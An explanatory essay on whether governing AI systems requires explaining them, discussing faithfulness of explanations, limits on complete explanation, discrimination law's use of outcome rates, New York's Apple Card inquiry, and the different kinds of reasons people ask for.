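# Does governing AI require explaining it?

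## The argument that governance depends on explanation

AI governance is the rules, institutions and practices by which people approve, direct, check, correct and answer for AI systems. Many laws, guidelines and academic writings assume that people can govern an AI system only if someone can say why it behaved as it did. Lending shows why this assumption is appealing. When a bank's software refuses an application and the applicant asks why, sometimes nobody at the company knows. The BCG Henderson Institute, a consultancy's think tank, recounts how a customer complained about a decision of this sort and Apple representatives reportedly told her, "I don't know why, but I swear we're not discriminating". The dispute is roughly about whether anyone can be sure that a system isn't discriminating without knowing why it made its decisions.

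The software in such cases is usually a trained model. Its behaviour comes from a large set of numbers, which a training procedure adjusts until the outputs fit past examples (here, the records of earlier borrowers). Developers choose the design and the data but not the individual numbers. Some trained models are interpretable, meaning simple enough for a person to follow. For example, anyone can rework by hand the decisions of a scoring table that adds points for income and subtracts points for each missed payment. The operators of a large neural network can print out every calculation between the application and the refusal, but there are too many to survey, and no single one stands for anything a person would recognise, as Buijsman (2026) points out in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*. People call such a system a black box, and they also use the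 term for a simple system whose owner keeps it secret.

An explanation is an account, given to someone, of why a system produced an output or behaves as it does. A system is explainable if the people who need such accounts can get them. The scoring table serves as its own explanation. The neural network needs a separate method to compute one afterwards, and this post hoc explanation can be wrong about the model. An explanation is faithful to the degree that it describes what actually produced the output. "Your income was too low" may be a sensible explanation to give an applicant, but it is unfaithful if the model refused her because of her postcode. In *Accountability of AI Under the Law*, Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues (2017) offer a way to check faithfulness. They treat an explanation as a simple rule that predicts what the model will do, and call it faithful to a case if the rule and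 the model still agree after someone changes the application slightly. If income was the reason, a somewhat higher income should turn the refusal into an approval.

### One refusal or the whole system

Explaining why a system made one decision is different from explaining how it decides in general, and an answer to one question can be nearly useless for the other. A bank might refuse one applicant because of payment history and the next because of income, but a regulator can't learn from either reason how the bank treats ten thousand applicants. Buijsman gives an example from driving, in which Tesla's software mistook the full moon for an orange traffic light and slowed cars down on the highway. The error is easy to explain afterwards by the moon's shape and colour, but that explanation doesn't show what else the software will misidentify.

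Explanations of single outputs, which computer scientists call local, are also much easier to produce than global explanations, which cover the system's general behaviour. *Explainability won't save AI*, a Brookings commentary by Jessica Newman of UC Berkeley, cites a 2020 study of 20 organisations in which local techniques were the most common and served mainly as sanity checks for the organisations' own engineers.

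Some regulators use the word "explanation" even more broadly. The UK's data protection authority, the ICO, distinguishes two types in *What goes into an explanation?* Outcome-based explanations describe what happened in a particular decision, while process-based explanations cover how an organisation governed the system through its design and deployment. A process-based explanation could be complete and accurate without covering why the model refused anyone.

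### The premises

Written out, the argument is short.

1. To govern a system, people must know why it behaved as it did.
2. Explanations supply that knowledge.
3. So a system must be explainable before people can govern it.

The argument is not valid as it stands. An explanation can tell people why a system made a decision, but the conclusion follows only if they have no other way of learning this. Whether that further claim is true depends on how much "explanation" covers. Doshi-Velez and colleagues describe an auditor who resubmits a loan application with only the applicant's race changed and checks whether the decision changes. If what the auditor learns counts as an explanation, the claim is true almost by definition. If an explanation has to come from the system or its seller, the claim is false, because the auditor needed only permission to run the system.

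The numbered argument concludes only that explanations are *necessary* for governance, meaning that people cannot govern without them. People also tend to conclude, without saying so, that explanations are *sufficient*, meaning that having them is enough. This second conclusion rests on different claims. A company relies on it when it adds an explanation tool to its product and considers the matter closed.

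| Claim | Which conclusion needs it | Where it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Governing a system takes knowing why it behaved as it did | Necessity | People can approve, check and correct it from a record of what it does |
| Only explanations give that knowledge | Necessity | Outsiders can find out by experiment |
| Explanations do give that knowledge | Sufficiency | The account is unfaithful, or its reader cannot follow it |
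| Knowing why is enough to govern | Sufficiency | Whoever knows has no power to change anything |

### Who holds it

The argument starts with how people hold one another accountable. The Berkman Klein Center's *Designing Artificial Intelligence to Explain Itself*, which introduced the paper by Doshi-Velez and colleagues, opens with the question "Why did you do that?". The right to ask this and expect an answer makes people accountable to one another, and the Center traces professional trust, legal liability and the legitimacy of governments to that accountability. The argument then extends the same question to machines.

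The paper, by a Harvard group of lawyers, computer scientists and cognitive scientists, is more cautious than this beginning suggests. It calls explanation "but one tool" for holding AI systems accountable, rather than a prerequisite. It says an explanation should answer at least one of three questions: what the main factors in a decision were, whether changing a certain factor would have changed the decision, and why two similar cases came out differently. It recommends that, for now, AI systems meet the standard of explanation that the law sets for humans. That standard is uneven. A judge who hands down a criminal sentence must give reasons, but nobody can compel a jury to say why it believed a witness.

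"Governance via Explainability" is a compact name for the position. It is the title of a chapter by David Danks, a professor of data science and philosophy at UC San Diego, in *The Oxford Handbook of AI Governance* (2025), edited by Bullock, Chen and colleagues. The chapter is in the section on the field's value foundations, between chapters on accountability and power. "Via" presents explainability as a route to governance, but not necessarily the only one. The handbook has separate chapters on transparency and audits.

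The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) lists explainability among its AI principles. In *Transparency and explainability (Principle 1.3)*, it asks for plain information on the factors and logic behind an output "where feasible and useful". A separate clause asks, without that qualification, for information that lets people challenge an output that harms them. The OECD therefore treats the ability to contest a decision as the firmer demand. Lawmakers in the EU and elsewhere have gone further and written duties to explain into law.

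Scholars have made stronger versions of the argument. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) makes explainability a condition of procedural justice, meaning fairness in how a decision is made, because people need it to understand their rights, spot errors and object. Buijsman's survey of the literature describes two more versions. Vredenburgh derives a right to explanations from people's interest in making an informed case for themselves. Lazar argues that those who hold power over others through AI owe them explanations as a matter of democratic legitimacy. On both views, people would be owed an explanation even if every decision were correct.

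*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) expresses the most ambitious hope, that interpretability research, which develops tools for examining a model's internal workings, could "in theory" let overseers inspect the model's reasoning itself. A reviewer can hold a human official to the documented reasons for a decision, but these may not be how the official actually decided. Inspecting the reasoning itself would be better than anything governments have with human experts, but it depends entirely on the tools working.

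In 2025 MIT Sloan Management Review and the Boston Consulting Group asked 30 AI experts to react to the statement "Effective human oversight reduces the need for explainability in AI systems". According to MIT Sloan Management Review's article *AI Explainability*, 77% disagreed or strongly disagreed. Several said that an overseer who cannot tell how the system reached its recommendation has nothing to check and ends up as a rubber stamp.

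Katia Walsh of Apollo Global Management disagreed, calling AI explainability "a fallacy" because the systems have become too complex for it. David Hardoon of Standard Chartered asked what needs explaining, to whom, and for what purpose. Alyssa Lefaivre Škopac of the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute sided with the majority but added that explainability is sometimes impossible, and that people must then rely on strong oversight and domain expertise. She thereby concedes that people can govern at least some systems without explanations. The 77% majority was about 23 of 30 people, and nobody asked them whether current explanation methods describe a model accurately.

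### Must anyone know why?

Buijsman sets out the case against requiring explanations, which rests mostly on results. London argues from medicine, where doctors have long used effective treatments that nobody could explain. A hospital that prefers an explainable diagnostic system to a more accurate one will leave some patients undiagnosed and send others for needless tests. Durán and Jongsma hold that a doctor may trust a chemotherapy dose from an opaque system if a reliable process produced it. They require more of a reliable process than a good test score. A system that rated people's criminality from photographs of their faces would not qualify, however well it scored, because expert knowledge gives no reason to think faces carry that information. Krishnan argues that discrimination shows up in the distribution of outcomes, so people can find and correct it without examining how the model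 works. If she is right, the Apple representatives could in principle have known that the system was not discriminating without knowing why it decided as it did.

Doshi-Velez and colleagues agree that explanation has alternatives. A safety record can justify trust in an automatic landing system, and people trust encryption because of mathematical proofs. But they also point out that statistical evidence cannot assign blame or innocence for a particular decision. This limit seems central to the argument. Although a regulator can use lending outcomes to judge whether a bank is fair overall, a rejected applicant cannot use them to learn whether her own refusal was a mistake.

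Buijsman thinks the critics are often wrong even by their own standard, outcomes. In high-risk settings a person usually makes the final decision and may ignore a model's good advice or follow its bad advice, so the decision's accuracy can differ from the model's. Mistakes in reasoning are also hard to contest when nobody can state the reasoning. He concedes that if an opaque system still leads to better results despite these problems, there is no outcome-based argument against using it.

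His own proposal requires an explanation of the decision rather than the model. A loan officer meets this requirement if she can fully account for a refusal without mentioning the opaque software that assisted her. Robbins (2019), in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, had earlier argued along similar lines that we ask people to explain only the decisions that call for it, and that we should treat AI the same way. Bryson (2019), in *Six kinds of explanation for AI (one is useless)*, went further, proposing to let vendors decide how much explanation of a model to provide, so long as the law holds them accountable for their software.

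### Do explanations supply the knowledge?

*Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* puts explainability among the conditions of justice, but warns that post hoc explanations do not always match a model's internal workings and can lead to overconfidence. In *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, Taylor (2023) doubts that anyone can get from automated systems the kind of "why" people want when they demand a right to explanation, and recommends judging the systems by their outcomes.

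Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, have a proof that complete explanations are sometimes impossible. Four things cannot hold together: the task is complex, the system does it well, a person can take in the explanation, and the explanation is completely faithful. They set the bar for complete faithfulness very high. Given the explanation and any input, one must be able to compute the probabilities of the system's outputs as precisely as one likes. For "a person can take it in" they require only that the explanation be short, since nobody can absorb an endless text. The result is an inequality, which holds up to small terms:

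*prediction error + length of the explanation ≥ complexity of the task*

Prediction error here is the average logarithm of the system's perplexity, a standard measure that is high when a model gives the right outputs little probability. Complexity is the average length of the shortest program that produces the right output from the input (its conditional Kolmogorov complexity). Intuitively, a complete explanation plus corrections for the system's errors describes the right output, so the two together can't be shorter than the shortest description of that output. If the task is very complex, then either the system performs badly or the explanation is too long to read.

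Suzuki and Wang conclude that policymakers should design governance on the premise that explanations will always be incomplete. That premise is reasonable for chatbots and image generators, whose outputs are long and intricate, but it matters much less for the loan. A refusal is one of two possible outputs, and a program that prints "yes" or "no" is tiny, so the right-hand side of the inequality is close to zero however complicated the model is. The applicant also asked only about her own case, not for a complete account of the bank's software, and the theorem allows a faithful answer to her question.

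### Would knowing why be enough?

In a commentary for Brookings, Newman accepts that explainability may be necessary for trust in AI but denies that it is likely to be sufficient. Her best example is the simple algorithm England used to assign students' exam grades. It gave weight to their schools' past results and so favoured rich schools. Learning how it worked led students to protest. An accurate explanation of an unfair rule gives people grounds to object, but it does not change the rule.

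In her account, part of the trouble is that people want different things from explainability. Engineers want to control and debug a system, while policymakers want to guard against bias and give individuals some say in decisions about them. Engineers build the tools, so the tools mostly serve their needs. *False Sense of Security in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024) describes the same danger in law, where compliance becomes box-ticking if EU and US regulators demand explanations that current methods cannot reliably provide.

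Newman would add independent audits and updated liability rules, because even if a person understands a decision, nobody may be obliged to listen to them. She cites the Loomis case in Wisconsin, which concerned an algorithm that scored criminal defendants for risk. The courts found that neither the defendant's inability to get an explanation of the score nor the concerns about racial bias amounted to a violation of due process.

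## What regulators, courts, auditors and operators need to know

A person can demand an explanation of an AI system only if someone owes her one. *The Concept of Accountability in AI Ethics and Governance* (Lechterman 2021) treats accountability as a relation in which someone answers to someone else, for something, by some standard. People who fill in these four parts differently will misunderstand each other. Lechterman uses the World Bank as an example. According to the political scientists Grant and Keohane, it is highly accountable to the governments that authorise it but very poorly accountable to the people its decisions affect, so its defenders and its critics can both be right. Lending software can be in the same position, because the bank sees default rates every month and can order changes, while a rejected applicant sees only the decision.

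Lechterman takes two terms from the philosopher Jeremy Waldron. Agent accountability means that someone who delegated a task checks how it went, as at the bank. Forensic accountability means tracing a harm to its source and deciding whom to blame. Explanations matter more for forensic accountability, because tracing a harm to its source requires asking why it happened.

### Six tasks

Much of the practical work of governing an AI system falls into six tasks. Some require why-information, which explains why a system behaved as it did rather than what it did or how often.

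| Task | Question | Who asks | Is it a why-question? | What answers it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approving a system for use | Does it work well enough, and for whom does it fail? | Regulators, buyers | Mostly not | Test results, records of design and data |
| Overseeing it in operation | Is it still working, and should I follow this output? | Operators, supervisors | Partly | Error rates, logs, known limits of use |
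| Detecting discrimination | Do groups fare differently? Did race or sex count against someone? | Regulators, auditors, plaintiffs | Not for differences between groups; yes for what counted against someone | Rates for each group; inputs, policies, matched comparisons |
| Letting a person contest a decision | Why did I get this result, and was it right? | The person affected, then a reviewer or court | Yes | The factors behind the decision, the data on file, the rules that applied |
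| Assigning responsibility after harm | What caused the harm, and who should have prevented it? | Victims, courts, insurers | Yes, though often about people | Logs, records of who did what, expert reconstruction |
| Repairing a fault | What produces the fault, and what change would stop it? | Engineers | Yes | Experiments on the model, then new tests |

A hospital buying diagnostic software wants to know the error rates for patients like its own and what data the developer used. In *Interpretability and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, Mittelstadt treats questions about design, testing and oversight as matters of transparency. He reserves interpretability for questions about how a model works or how it reached an output. He thinks regulators may still need interpretable models, or explanations of particular decisions, to audit a system properly, but that these play a supporting role.

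The ICO's process-based explanations count as transparency. Mittelstadt reports that the ICO and the Alan Turing Institute also list six things an explanation can cover: the rationale for a decision, who is responsible, what data went in, and what the organisation did about fairness, safety and performance, and social impact. A body that approves systems could do most of its work without the rationale.

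An operator needs to know whether the system still performs as it did in testing, which she can check using error rates and logs. She also has to decide whether to follow a particular output, and an explanation of that output can help. For example, a radiologist who learns that the software flagged a smudge on the scan will ignore the flag. But she would do about as well if she knew beforehand that the software fails on smudged scans.

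Someone who contests a decision wants to know what counted against her and whether it should have. Sometimes she only needs to see the data on file. In 2013 the Federal Trade Commission found that 5% of consumers' credit reports contained errors serious enough to raise the cost of borrowing, according to the New York State Department of Financial Services' *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021). An applicant whose file wrongly lists a missed payment can object to it without knowing anything about the model. If the file is correct, she has no basis for an objection until someone tells her how the bank used it.

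When an AI system causes harm, much of the explanation lies outside the model. Yao (2021), in *Explanatory Pluralism in Explainable AI*, compares explaining such a harm to investigating an air crash. Investigators form a hypothesis from the flight recorder, which preserves the state of the plane just before the accident. They then examine the pilots, the maintenance crews and the operating procedures, because the cause often lies there. Lechterman describes the difficulty for AI as one of "many hands", because developers combine outside datasets with outside software, and many different people label the data and build and test the models. Better record-keeping would sometimes solve this, but some chains of contributions are too convoluted for anyone to disentangle. He also cites Helen Nissenbaum's point that people can be accountable for things they did not do, as owners are for their pets.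 If a legislature makes sellers accountable for their software in the same way, victims have to explain less about why the harm happened.

Repair requires the most knowledge. An engineer can restore an earlier version without knowing what went wrong, and she can test whether the fault is gone in particular cases. But unless she knows what caused the fault, she can only guess whether it is gone in the cases she hasn't tested.

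### Who needs to understand what

Most discussion of explainability concerns what engineers need. In *Different “Intelligibility” for Different Folks*, Zhou and Danks (2020) argue that engineers are one of three groups, each of which needs to understand something different. Their argument is philosophical and not based on a survey of what people want. They start from the claim that intelligibility and accuracy matter only so far as they help people reach their goals, so whether a system is intelligible depends on who needs to understand it.

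Zhou and Danks use face recognition as their running example. A person whom the system identifies cannot rebuild it and at most controls what goes into it. She needs to know what would have changed the result, such as her appearance, the lighting or the state of the camera, but not how the system computes it. Zhou and Danks compare this to knowing that a function returns *x*² − *y*². A program could square both numbers and subtract, or it could multiply *x* + *y* by *x* − *y*, and somebody who only supplies *x* and *y* has no reason to care which. Test queries can reveal how outputs depend on inputs even for a deep neural network.

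A user of the system, such as a police officer, needs to know what a match means and when it is reliable. If the developers wrote design documents, those should contain most of this information. A good accuracy figure alone is not enough, because the officer may be unable to tell whether it covers a new case. An engineer who wants to change the system needs to know what causes its behavior, from the training data to the model's internal states. Zhou and Danks concede that existing methods almost never make deep networks intelligible in this sense.

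If Zhou and Danks are right, a common argument against explainability fails. It holds that intelligible models are a subset of all models, so the best of them can at most equal the best model overall and will usually be worse. Zhou and Danks answer that this assumes accuracy is everyone's only goal and that intelligibility depends only on the model. Their account also weakens the appeal to trade secrets, since only engineers need the details that companies want to protect. Publishing those details may not help other people. Lechterman recounts that when Reddit released the code of its content moderation algorithm, prominent computer scientists could not agree on how to interpret it.

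The account fits contestation less well. Zhou and Danks assume that an affected person wants to know which inputs to change, which suits an applicant who hopes to get the loan next year. But an applicant who thinks the refusal was unlawful wants to know what the bank held against her. Suppose the model marked her down for both her income and her postcode. "With $5,000 more income you would have got the loan" can then be true and useful, but leave out the postcode, her best ground for complaint. Zhou and Danks also accept that a false statement can make a system more intelligible if the falsehood makes no difference to the person's goals. For someone who only wants the loan, a false statement about the postcode could meet that condition.

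Yao sorts explanations by what they allow someone to change. The idea comes from the philosopher James Woodward, who holds roughly that X causes Y if changing X would change Y or the probability of Y. A good explanation of an AI system then points to something that a person could alter to get a different result, and Yao distinguishes four types:

- *Diagnostic* explanations identify what led a model to a particular output, so that someone can change that output.
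- *Expectation* explanations describe how a model behaves in general. Someone who wants different guarantees has to change its design.
- *Explication* explanations put an output into terms that a person can grasp, and the thing to change is the presentation.
- *Role* explanations concern whether a model should be doing the job at all. The remedy may be a human reviewer or a new rule.

No type of explanation can replace another. Learning that a doctor was qualified settles whether they were allowed to prescribe, but if a patient got the wrong drug, someone still has to find out whether the doctor misjudged the case or the diagnostic tools failed. Similarly, if a critic asks whether software should be deciding on loans, a bank doesn't answer the question with a chart of how much each applicant's income counted. Yao would call the tools behind such charts "AI Model Diagnostics", so that people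 do not give them too much authority.

The types depend on one another, since an account that an applicant can follow is worth little unless it rests on an accurate diagnosis. Role explanations seem the weakest of the four. Someone can show that a model's use is acceptable without saying why it produced an output, and doing so is closer to justifying the use than to explaining the output.

### Unequal outcomes and unequal treatment

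Some questions in discrimination law are about why an employer made a decision, and others can be answered with rates. US employment law separates *disparate treatment*, where an employer treats someone worse because of race, sex or another protected characteristic, from *disparate impact*, where a neutral policy falls harder on one group. Both come under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) enforces. *EEOC Rescinds Its Long-Standing Criminal History Guidance In 2-1 Vote* (2026), by the law firm Duane Morris, uses criminal records as an example. An employer who treats two applicants with comparable records differently because of their race engages in disparate treatment. An employer who applies one policy to everyone may still be liable for disparate impact if the policy disproportionately excludes one race and isn't needed for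 the job.

The Supreme Court first recognised disparate impact claims in 1971, in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, according to Mondaq's *EEOC Issues Directive To Close All Pending Charges Alleging Only Disparate Impact*. Duke Power required a certain level of education, or a pass in an internal test, for jobs in its best-paid departments. The Court held the requirement unlawful because of its effect on racial minorities.

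A claim of this kind can begin with rates alone. The Code of Federal Regulations (2024) contains a rule of thumb for employers, the four-fifths rule. Under it, agencies generally see evidence of adverse impact when a group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of the rate for the group with the highest rate. In an example from Raghavan and Kim (2026), in *Limitations of Four Fifths Rule*, a tool selects 67% of Black applicants and 90% of white applicants:

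*67 ÷ 90 ≈ 0.74, which is less than 0.80*

The tool fails because it selected less than 72% of the Black applicants, and four-fifths of 90% is 72%. Anyone with the two selection rates can do this calculation, whether the tool is a scoring table or a neural network. The EEOC's *Title VII and AI* (2023) covered how existing rules on adverse impact may apply to selection tools that use AI.

The ratio is a crude measure, though. A tool that selects 72% of one group and 90% of another passes, even though it rejects 28% of the first group and only 10% of the second. The ratio is also unstable when the numbers are small. If an employer picks two of three Black applicants and nine of ten white applicants, the ratio is again 74%, but picking one more Black applicant would reverse the result.

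A disparity in rates is also only the first step in a case. National Law Review's *EEOC Moves to Revoke Long-Standing Guidance on Criminal Background Checks* (2026) describes the later steps. The plaintiff has to name a particular practice and show that it causes the disparity. The employer can then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity, but the plaintiff can still win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative.

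"Causes" refers to the effect of the hiring practice as a whole. If applicants face an interview and then a software test, the pass rates for each stage will usually show where the gap arises. The employer's defence depends largely on whether the scores predict good work, and the plaintiff's reply on whether another tool would do the job with a smaller gap. Both sides can gather that evidence without explaining individual scores.

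Someone who alleges unequal treatment has to show what the decision was based on. Approval rates may raise suspicion, but they cannot show this, because a bank could approve men and women at the same rate and still have refused one woman for being a woman, or approve them at very different rates without considering sex. The plaintiff needs information about why the decision was made, but it does not have to be an explanation from the software's owner. A written policy of lower limits for women would be enough, as would a list of the model's inputs that included sex. The auditor's experiment in *Accountability of AI Under the Law*, which changes only the applicant's race, might also be enough.

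The federal government has been retreating from discrimination claims about outcomes. After an executive order in April 2025, the EEOC told its staff to close most pending investigations based only on disparate impact, Mondaq reports. On 16 October 2026 it sent the White House a final rule that would rescind its guidance on identifying adverse impact, according to National Law Review's *EEOC Sends OIRA Final Rule Rescinding Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (2026). Private plaintiffs can still sue, because Title VII itself creates liability for disparate impact.

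A separate proposal, at an earlier stage, would end the guidelines' requirement that employers keep data for analysing their selection procedures by race, sex and ethnicity. This proposal may matter more for evidence, because nobody can calculate a group's selection rate without knowing who belongs to it.

### The Apple Card inquiry

Apple and Goldman Sachs Bank launched the Apple Card, a credit card, in August 2019. The bank decided who got credit and how much. On 7 November a tech entrepreneur began complaining on Twitter that the bank had offered him a credit limit 20 times his wife's, although the couple filed joint tax returns and lived in a state where spouses generally share property. He blamed sex discrimination, suggested the bank was using a "black box" algorithm, and said a customer service agent could not explain the difference. An Apple co-founder then reported that he too had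 got far better terms than his wife. The customers were asking why one spouse had received less than the other and whether the bank discriminated against women.

To examine the question about women, New York's financial regulator, the Department of Financial Services, obtained the bank's underwriting data on nearly 400,000 New York applicants, covering the period from the launch to the first complaints. It ran a regression, which estimates how an outcome varies with one characteristic, such as sex, while others stay fixed. Without needing an explanation of any individual decision, the Department found that women and men with equivalent credit characteristics had similar outcomes.

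A regression of this kind can give a different result from the four-fifths comparison. Suppose a bank approves 90% of applicants with strong credit and 40% of those with weak credit, whatever their sex. If 80% of the men and 40% of the women have strong credit, the bank approves 80% of men (0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 40) and 60% of women (0.4 × 90 + 0.6 × 40). The ratio is 75%, which would fail the four-fifths rule, but a regression that holds credit strength fixed shows no difference between the sexes.

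The Department acknowledged that lenders who consider only income and credit history can still perpetuate past discrimination, because both reflect it. Whether lenders should correct for this is a dispute about standards, and Lechterman argues that accountability can be used to check whether people meet a standard but not to decide which one they should adopt. The Department did not publish approval rates by sex or the figures from its regression, so outsiders cannot see how far the raw rates diverged.

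To look for intentional discrimination, the Department reviewed several thousand pages of records and written responses. It found no policy of lower limits for women, and it found that the bank had a programme for keeping prohibited characteristics out of its model. It also asked the bank to explain its decisions about each person who had complained to the Department, so here the regulator did use explanations of individual decisions. The bank named the factors in every case, including credit score, income, debts and missed payments. None was unlawful, and the decisions appeared to follow the bank's credit policy. The Department mentions no test of whether different values for those factors would have changed the decisions, so this part of its finding depends on the bank having reported the factors faithfully.

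In March 2021 the Department announced that it had found no evidence of disparate treatment or disparate impact, but had found deficiencies in customer service and transparency. Apple representatives had sworn that the company wasn't discriminating, and a regulator could largely check that claim from the outcomes.

Answering the customers' question about their own limits did require explaining individual decisions, and the reasons were fairly ordinary. Spouses who shared bank accounts typically had different credit scores. Sometimes only one was named on the mortgage, or one had several credit cards and the other had one. The bank could supply this information when the regulator asked. The complainants couldn't see how the system had decided mostly because nobody had told them.

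The bank made some corrections without any public explanation. Within days of the complaints, it reviewed the two wives' files again and raised their limits to match their husbands'. It also dropped a rule that made customers wait six months before appealing. In June 2020 the bank and Apple introduced a programme that gave some rejected applicants step-by-step instructions for getting approval, such as paying off overdue balances. Zhou and Danks think affected people need this kind of information. By the time of the Department's report, more than 70,000 people had enrolled and the bank had approved nearly 5,000 of them.

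The programme was no use to the entrepreneur's wife because the bank had not rejected her. Federal law required lenders to explain refusals, but not the amount or terms of the credit they granted, so the bank did not legally owe her a reason for its low offer.

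## Causes, reasons and justifications

The entrepreneur who complained about the Apple Card wanted to know why his wife's credit limit was so much lower than his. A list of the factors in her file might have shown him what lowered it, but not why the bank used those factors or whether it should have. People use "why" to ask all three questions, and much of the disagreement about explaining AI comes from answering one when somebody asked another.

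### Four answers to one refusal

Suppose a bank's model estimates each applicant's chance of default, and the bank refuses anyone above 8%. One applicant spends 45% of her income on debt payments and has missed two payments. The model estimates her chance of default at 12%, so the bank refuses her.

A *causal* explanation describes what brought the refusal about. By a common test, which Taylor adopts, something is a cause if the event would not have happened without it. Many things pass this test, including the applicant's debts, the 8% limit, the records of earlier borrowers that shaped the model, and her application itself. A full description of the model's arithmetic is also a causal explanation, though hardly anyone could use it.

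A *contrastive* explanation says why one thing happened rather than another, so it mentions only the causes that differ between the two. Her debts are a good explanation of why the bank refused her rather than approved her if the estimate would drop to 7% with debt payments at 35% of her income. But if her brother got the loan with the same income and debts, her debts can't explain why the bank treated them differently, although her missed payments can if he has none. The Apple Card customers also wanted a contrastive explanation.

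*Motivating* reasons are the considerations that moved someone to act. In *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, Robbins distinguishes them from a description of physical movements, using the example of his daughter hitting her brother. Asked why, she could truthfully say that she raised her arm and moved it forward fast, but her father wants to hear that her brother took her favourite toy. A loan officer's motivating reason for refusing a loan might be that she expects a default, or that she dislikes the applicant. Software has no motives, so the closest equivalent is the motives of the people behind it, such as the managers who set the limit at 8% because they wanted smaller losses.

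*Normative* reasons count in favour of an act, whether or not anyone acted on them. In *Justifiability and AI*, Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) describe a man who donates blood because he suspects he has an infectious disease and knows the blood service will test him for it. His motivating reason explains the donation but doesn't justify it, because he could have gone to his doctor without putting anyone at risk. To justify the bank's refusal, someone has to show that there was good reason to refuse.

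| Question | A possible answer for this applicant | What would undermine the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Causal: what brought the refusal about? | Her file led the model to estimate 12%, above the bank's limit | The bank would have refused her whatever was in the file |
| Contrastive: why refusal rather than approval? | Her debt payments take 45% of her income, and at 35% she would have got the loan | With lower debts, the estimate stays above 8% |
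| Motivating: what moved the people who decided? | Managers set the limit to reduce losses | Internal emails show that they wanted to keep out people from certain districts |
| Normative: was there good reason to refuse? | She would probably have struggled to repay | People with files like hers usually repay |

Each answer needs different evidence. Someone can check the contrastive answer by rerunning the model with different debts, but that won't establish the managers' motives. The managers' emails might help with motives, but not with how often similar borrowers repay.

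### Asking software for its reasons

Taylor says people want explanations so that they can check decisions for fairness, keep some control over their own lives, and find out whether a system is harming society. She argues that these aims often require more than knowing what caused a decision. In her example, a mortgage lender tells an applicant that her lack of a long loan history counted against her. The applicant can start to build one, but she can't judge whether the decision was fair, because loan history might matter as a sign of responsible borrowing or only because it goes with being well off. Taylor thinks the applicant also needs the motivation and justification for using loan history. She concludes that the case for explainable AI is often a case for the kind of explanation people give of their own actions.

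A right to explanation faces three problems. First, Taylor treats it as an open empirical question whether anyone can reliably find the factors that made a difference in the most complex systems. Second, asking software for its reasons may make no more sense than asking a cloud why it rained on you. Third, companies and governments would have to accept far more scrutiny than bank managers ever faced. Taylor doesn't think this last problem is decisive, but she holds that a right exists only if the case for it is strong enough to justify the burden it imposes. She also rejects the fallback that an explanation need only exist in principle, because people can't use an explanation that nobody can give them.

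Taylor's point about reasons seems weaker in lending than it first appears. The model gives weight to loan history because, among past borrowers, people with short histories defaulted more often. Whether they defaulted because they were irresponsible or because they were poor is a question about borrowers, which an analyst can study by comparing people of similar wealth. A human underwriter who used the same rule of thumb might not know the answer either. The bank's managers, who do have motives, chose to keep using loan history. Taylor accepts that software can have reasons "by proxy" in this way, but says that companies usually keep those reasons hidden as well. A regulator who can demand records can often overcome that secrecy, as New York's did in the Apple Card inquiry.

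Taylor proposes judging automated decisions by their outcomes. She compares this with the philosopher Kate Manne's account of misogyny, which treats it as something women face rather than something men feel, so nobody has to prove what a man felt. Similarly, Taylor thinks that if automated decisions consistently favour the rich, that is enough to act on without examining how the system reached them.

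Looking at outcomes works well for unfairness between groups and for harm to society. It works much less well for individual control, because an applicant can't tell from approval rates what to change. Taylor concedes that it is unclear how well outcomes can serve each of her original aims.

### Is a good reason enough?

Babic and colleagues also give up on finding a system's motivating reasons, but they want to replace them with normative ones. They object to post hoc methods that fit a simple model around a single decision, because these give people a rationalisation that may not hold for the next applicant. People who ask for an explanation expect to hear what actually produced the decision. In their view, people have a right to a justification instead. A system is justifiable if there is a sufficiently acceptable ethical case for the way it distributes expected benefits and harms.

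They argue, in part, that understanding a system doesn't make it acceptable. They imagine a simple, transparent rule for allocating organs that is fair except that it lowers the chances of anyone who drives a red sports car. People who understood this rule would trust it less. They also compare automated decisions with court judgments. An appeals judge usually checks whether the trial judge's stated reasons are sound and whether she made legal errors. He doesn't try to work out what actually led her to the decision, which she may not know herself.

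They allow in a footnote, however, that evidence of a bribe would be relevant. This exception is important because a bribed judge can write an excellent opinion, and few people would want her decision to stand. Similarly, under disparate treatment law, if a bank refused a woman a loan because of her sex, finding a sound financial reason in her file afterwards doesn't excuse the discrimination. So people at least sometimes object to what produced a decision even when good reasons support it.

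Their main example is a queue of 100 people who need kidneys. Fifty are Black, in their twenties and in good health. The other fifty are white, in their fifties and in poor health. An algorithm puts all the white patients in the first 50 places and Tom, who is Black, in 57th. Justifying Tom's place would involve weighing his need, his chance of a successful transplant and the years he could expect to gain, and might also involve ruling out race as a factor whatever the consequences. It is hard to see how anyone could justify his place on these grounds.

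Babic and colleagues then consider a possible defence, that the hospital drew lots. They don't settle whether a fair process could excuse such an outcome, and suspect that the answer varies. Lots might be acceptable for scarce vaccines in an emergency but wrong for organs in ordinary times. A more basic problem is that a fair lottery would produce this queue only about once in 10²⁹ draws, because there are about 10²⁹ ways to arrange 50 Black and 50 white patients by race. Nobody should accept the lottery as a justification without proof that it took place, and that proof is information about what caused the queue.

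The same is true of the flu example from Babic and colleagues, in which a health service treats the sickest patients first and finds that it refuses Black patients four times as often as white patients. If the white patients really are sicker, the policy may still be justified. If the service is failing to detect illness in Black patients, the policy probably isn't justified. Babic and colleagues say the verdict depends on why the imbalance occurs, so a justification here requires why-information. Doctors could get that information without looking inside the model, by examining a sample of the patients the service turned away and counting how many in each group were seriously ill.

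An example from Robbins poses a problem for judging decisions by normative reasons alone. A chess player makes a move because it leaves the board looking balanced, and it happens to be the best move available. The move is justified, but nobody should take her advice on the next one. Similarly, people shouldn't use software that flags a man as dangerous because of his race, even if he is dangerous.

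A defender of justifiability can reply that bad reasons eventually produce bad results, so testing enough cases will expose them. This is often true, but it depends on somebody seeing the results. A bank finds out which borrowers default, but usually not whether the people it refused would have repaid.

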